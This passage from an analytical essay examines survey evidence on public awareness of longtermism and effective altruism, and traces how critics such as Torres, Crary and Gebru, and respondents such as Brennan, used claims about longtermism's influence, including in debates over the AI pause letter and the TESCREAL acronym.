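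Longtermism's leading philosophers are just as obscure. Only about 1–2% of people in the 2025 survey claimed to have heard of William MacAskill or Nick Bostrom, about the same as for an invented person, while about 20% said they had heard of Bankman-Fried. MacAskill was little known even though he had tried to reach the public with a bestselling book about longtermism in 2022.

The survey partly supports Torres's exception for elite universities. Among people who had been to university, those who had attended one of a selected group of elite institutions were more likely to know about effective altruism. But in an earlier survey, from April 2022, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 7.9% of students at the top 50 American universities had heard of effective altruism by its looser standard, and 4.1% by its stricter one. Most of these students had probably never heard of longtermism either,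 since so few knew of the movement it is part of. Rethink Priorities thought that young people working in Silicon Valley would be much more likely than average to know about effective altruism, but had no separate sample of them.

The 2022 survey also produced higher figures for the whole population, at 6.7% on the looser standard and 2.6% on the stricter one. Differences in method are a more likely explanation than such a large fall in awareness by 2024, given that the FTX scandal came in between. The 2022 survey recruited its 6,130 participants through a single online platform, and its researchers suspected that some had looked up the term before explaining it. People whose explanations met the stricter standard were over three times as likely as the whole sample to claim to know "gastronomic realism", an extremely obscure term. In the later surveys, the researchers rejected explanations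 that people had copied or lightly reworded from websites.

One forum reader thought that even 2.6% was far too high an estimate of the share of Americans who had heard of effective altruism, and suggested 0.1%. A researcher replied that this would mean only about fifty people had heard of it for every one who was moderately engaged in it, which seemed too few. Neither doubted that the great majority of Americans had never heard of it.

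The main limitation is that all these surveys cover only the United States, and not Britain, where much of longtermism began, or the rest of the world. A commenter on another Rethink Priorities post wrote that the low American figures had led their group to commission a survey in the Netherlands. Rethink Priorities doesn't appear to have published a 2026 wave. It is also close to the movement it studies, and uses its results to suggest where effective altruists could do more outreach. This is a reason for caution about its questions on whether people like effective altruism, but matters less for the awareness figures, which are unflattering to the movement.

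Longtermism stayed obscure partly because effective altruists chose to do less outreach. According to 80,000 Hours, they shifted their efforts around 2017 from reaching new people to helping those already interested find high-impact jobs. Growth in web traffic and media coverage slowed, while the number of committed members kept rising. By 2021 effective altruists were giving outreach more priority again, because they feared running out of new recruits.

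## How later critics of effective altruism and AI safety used the claim

After 2021, some writers quoted the sentence from Torres's magazine essay, some cited the essay to make another point, and some made a similar claim with no sign that they had taken it from Torres. Counting all three groups as influenced by the sentence would exaggerate its effect on later criticism.

### Quotations and citations in 2021

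MetaFilter users were arguing about Torres's claim within an hour of its being posted there. In the thread *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life*, one reader wrote that they had never heard the term "longtermism" before. Another broadly accepted Torres's argument but doubted that longtermism's influence was difficult to overstate, since nobody outside the bubble cared about it. Two people replied that the bubble was powerful enough to matter. One pointed out that Silicon Valley had created the gig economy, and the other that the rich entrepreneurs who listen to longtermists can affect everyone else. These replies explain how an obscure view could have large effects, but the gig economy is a poor example, because technology companies built it without any help from longtermism.

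A month later the audio service Curio released a 47-minute reading of Torres's essay and used the sentence to advertise it.

Rupert Read cited the essay in The Conversation but didn't quote the sentence. He wrote that a "big-tech/industrial/academic complex" was taking money and attention away from real long-term thinking, and he called the view Torres attacks "almost hegemonic". Read was comparing it with other conceptions of long-termism, and one conception can dominate the others even if hardly anyone uses the word, so his claim isn't necessarily bigger than Torres's. His examples of influential people were Thiel and Tallinn, who also appear in Torres's essay.

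Peter Singer published "The Hinge of History" on 8 October 2021, eleven days before Torres's essay came out. The article is therefore not a response to the essay, though Singer too wants to turn attention from extinction back to present suffering.

### Whether to answer Torres

Longtermists had to decide how much attention to give the essay. When Balwit posted *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* on the EA Forum, one reader considered the criticisms sloppy and asked why she had gone to so much trouble, when one or two thousand words on the worst misrepresentations would have been enough. Balwit replied that several people outside the movement had asked her about Torres's essays and she had had no good response. Another reader expected to send her post to academic colleagues. A former organiser of a local group said the essays had led many members to express serious concerns about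 longtermism. These remarks are better evidence of Torres's reach than the early quotations, because they describe people who came to think less of longtermism.

One commenter urged Balwit to rewrite her reply for Aeon or Current Affairs, where people who had read Torres might see it. Another reason was that Wikipedia editors prefer sources with editorial control, so they were likely to cite Torres's essays and ignore rebuttals on a forum. Wikipedia's article on longtermism already cited Torres's Aeon essay.

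Another reader thought a rebuttal might backfire, because it would have to set out Torres's arguments in detail and could send more people to the original. They preferred an article that made the case for longtermism instead. A committed longtermist found this "extremely worrying" and wrote that hiding criticism because the stakes are enormous was exactly the logic Torres was criticising. The reader replied that a fair article on longtermism would have to include some criticism, but that Torres's wasn't usable.

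"Hiding" seems too strong a word for a choice about where to publish, especially under a long public post about the essay. Still, keeping the replies on the forum meant many of Aeon's readers would see only Torres's side. Five months later another commenter defended that trade-off. They feared that enough bad press would make even open-minded people nervous about being seen to take longtermism seriously, which could hurt recruitment and funding.

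Torres's criticism of longtermism came up again in August 2022, after Torres had written about the subject for Salon. In *Thoughts on Émile P. Torres' new article*, a reader new to Torres suspected that many of the quotations were out of context, but asked for the strongest version of the criticism. Another forum user recommended the advice of Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who found it better to explain his own views more clearly than to reply directly to critics.

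One commenter countered that Torres's own outlook, which they took to be something like degrowth environmentalism, had more supporters than longtermism and much more political influence. The commenter gave no evidence, but if that is right, longtermism can't rank very high in influence among all ideologies.

Voting on these sites also affected how many people saw Torres's side. *A Harmful Idea*, Torres's answer to Balwit, scored −41 on LessWrong. A reader of *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* withdrew a downvote because the forum had no way to vote in disagreement with a post without making it less visible.

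### The claim after MacAskill's book and the fall of FTX

Longtermism received much more publicity in the summer of 2022. MacAskill promoted his book *What We Owe the Future* with a New Yorker profile and an appearance on The Daily Show, and Time put the book on its cover. Musk, who had more than 120 million Twitter followers, tweeted that the book was "a close match for my philosophy".

By August 2022, Torres's critics and allies had to describe a view that was no longer so obscure. In *Understanding "longtermism"*, a Salon article from that month, Torres (2022) described it as a quasi-religious worldview. The headline, which an editor may have chosen, called it "suddenly influential", although Torres had written ten months earlier that its influence was already difficult to overstate. *Against Longtermism with Émile Torres* (2022), a podcast episode from the same month, stayed closer to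 the Aeon essay. Its presenters said in their introduction that most people had never heard of longtermism, and that many wealthy and influential people had adopted it. They may well have got this pairing from Torres, who was their guest, but they didn't quote the sentence from the essay.

The philosopher Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), in Radical Philosophy, came even closer to Torres's claim, saying that longtermism had "notable influence in Silicon Valley and elite universities" but had "flown mostly under the radar" until MacAskill's book. Torres had named the same two places as exceptions to the general ignorance of longtermism, while Crary names them as places where it has influence, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend. She cites the Aeon essay for its account of how longtermist reasoning could justify terrible acts, and thanks Torres for helpful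 correspondence. She doesn't cite it for the remark about influence, so it is likely but unproven that she drew that remark from Torres.

Crary also argues that longtermism is influential because its advocates leave the economic system alone and tell people who got rich under it that they can save the world. She points out that when MacAskill and Ord discuss climate change, they focus on technology and agreements to cut emissions, and hardly consider deeper social change. MacAskill does write that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because he then recommends giving to effective nonprofits.

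Crary's argument is a more developed version of Torres's charge that longtermism serves the rich, but it still doesn't show that donors chose longtermism for that reason. Many other philosophies would also leave the economic system unchanged, and they have attracted no billionaires. Crary accepts that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere.

Crary thought the FTX scandal mattered less than the power of private donors to decide what counts as a public priority, a problem that would remain even if every donor obeyed the law. FTX's charitable fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. After the exchange collapsed, journalists accused longtermists of indulging rich donors' fantasies without asking where the money came from.

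In an interview with Current Affairs in May 2023, Torres said that longtermism was still "enormously powerful" after the collapse. Torres had heard from people in the technology industry that it was "absolutely ubiquitous in Silicon Valley", and cited Musk's tweet and an August 2022 article saying that foreign policy circles and the UN were beginning to embrace the view. Torres also said that longtermists had been working "somewhat behind the scenes" to influence governments and billionaires. Most of this is again evidence of access and sympathy. Torres's new claim was that longtermism motivates a fair amount of the research aimed at human-level AI.

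By about this time, people were also calling longtermism influential without limiting the claim to Silicon Valley or adding that few people had heard of it. FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia*, an article from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, begins by calling longtermism "one of the most influential ideas of our time" with neither qualification, although Torres was one of its two main interviewees. The article's examples include a Welsh law that advises public bodies to consider effects over 25 years, but it says such policies are a long way from mind-uploading.

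### The letter calling for a pause in AI training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. According to *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023), they described the letter's hypothetical risks as "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism" that ignores the harm AI already does.

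The four authors weren't surprised that a "longtermist organization" had written the letter. They associated the institute with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people, which closely resembles the one Torres describes in Aeon. The resemblance doesn't show that they took the idea from the essay. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

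Journalists added evidence about who funded and supported the AI moratorium letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* identifies the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter set priorities for AI that benefit the institute's supporters. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reports that many experts had linked some of the letter's organisers and supporters to longtermism.

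This evidence concerns the people behind the letter. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, and the number of computing professionals among them dismayed the four critics. Nobody showed that most of the signatories were longtermists. If they weren't, either longtermists had persuaded them to worry about the wrong thing or they had their own reasons to worry.

*Existential alarms about AI and longtermism*, a June 2023 blog post about warnings that AI could cause human extinction, quoted Torres's sentence. Torres had written it mainly about donors and philosophers, but in this context a reader could take it as an explanation of why people were afraid of AI.

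### Whether AI safety depends on longtermism

Most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within decades, so it would kill many people alive today. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that present people have reason enough to act. Balwit notes that some people argue for reducing existential risk entirely on behalf of those alive now. Ozy Brennan, who writes about effective altruism, argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the real dispute between Torres and longtermists is about facts, since someone who thinks AI might kill everyone in 30 years will worry about AI more than climate change, whatever their philosophy.

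Thornley's example, in which $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, allows a rough check on this. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the spending saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or 0.008 lives per $100, not counting future generations. The best present-day charities save roughly three times as many lives per $100.

So a donor who cares only about people alive now should choose the charities, unless they think the chance of success is at least three times what the example assumes. A government could still reasonably fund the work, because $12,500 per life is far less than rich countries often spend to prevent a death. On these numbers, people can think AI safety is worth paying for without accepting longtermism, but they may need longtermism to put AI safety ahead of everything else. The result depends heavily on a probability nobody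 can measure.

Balwit gives another reason to favour AI over climate change, without mentioning future people. Philanthropists spend $5–9 billion a year on climate change, and governments and companies spend hundreds of billions more, so an extra dollar may do more good in a field with far less money. Crary suspects that longtermists like AI as a problem because, unlike climate change, it seems solvable with the tools they already have.

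The argument in one of Torres's own examples also holds without longtermism. Torres told FARSIGHT that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, wants countries to be willing to attack data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. As Torres explains the reasoning, a nuclear war might kill five billion people but leave three billion to carry on civilisation. But three billion survivors are better than none even if nobody else is ever born. The argument depends on Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will kill everyone, which a critic should challenge first. In the same article, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, says he has never met a longtermist who condones violence.

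Critics can still object that longtermists decide which dangers researchers study. Crary points out that longtermist organisations fund research on misaligned AI and engineered diseases without answering to voters. Brennan replies that every social movement raises money and talks to officials. That is a good answer to the suggestion of a conspiracy, but it doesn't address Crary's complaint about accountability, which she extends to large foundations in general. The source of the money doesn't show how dangerous AI is, but it can help explain why extinction gets so much attention compared with, say, racist or sexist bias in AI systems. Mitchell's objection to the pause letter was partly about this difference in attention.

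### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). At an event covered in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had approached Torres about a paper out of interest in the AGI movement's links to eugenics. Torres recalled that the same names kept appearing in connection with several ideologies. Bostrom, for example, had close ties to two of the groups besides longtermism, and FHI shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Repeating all these connections throughout the paper was unmanageable, so they made up an acronym.

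In June 2023 Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traced both AI's boosters and its "doomers" to TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope for posthuman minds spread through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. The rationalists are a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason.

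Gebru and Torres published their paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue that much of the drive towards AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that the movement to build it uses the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which people can test for safety. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal.

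The acronym also changed who was said to be unaware of the ideology. Torres had written in 2021 that the public didn't know about longtermism. Globaia, an organisation that summarised the paper for general readers, wrote that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. That could be true, since people often absorb assumptions without knowing where they came from, but it makes the claim harder to test. If an engineer has never heard of longtermism, that would normally count as evidence against its influence, but it is consistent with this version of the claim.

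Brennan's reply, which appeared in the magazine Asterisk and on the EA Forum, accepts part of the thesis. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths. But both assume that AI will transform the world and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Brennan thinks TESCREAL is a useful name for such shared assumptions.

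Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres has since written that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists. This answers part of the objection, but not the harder case of someone who works on AI safety because they don't want their children to die. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he was apparently great friends with cosmists, though he had never met one.

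Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. On that question Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen, so membership in the bundle is a poor guide to the AI policies someone wants.

Columnists and essayists soon took up the term "TESCREAL", including writers in the Financial Times and Scientific American. Gebru and Torres later applied it to American politics, saying that Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and second presidency supported TESCREAL ideals, especially because of his collaboration with Musk. A bundle that covers Musk, Andreessen, Yudkowsky and the founders of effective altruism is influential, but much of that influence belongs to people who disagree with longtermists about what to do, so not all of it is evidence for Torres's original claim.

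Critics also raised political objections. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and his co-author Eli Sennesh called the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. In 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar described it as "highly polemical" and said it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Lazar's point about history is the more serious one, because companies also have a commercial reason to want machines that can do most human work.
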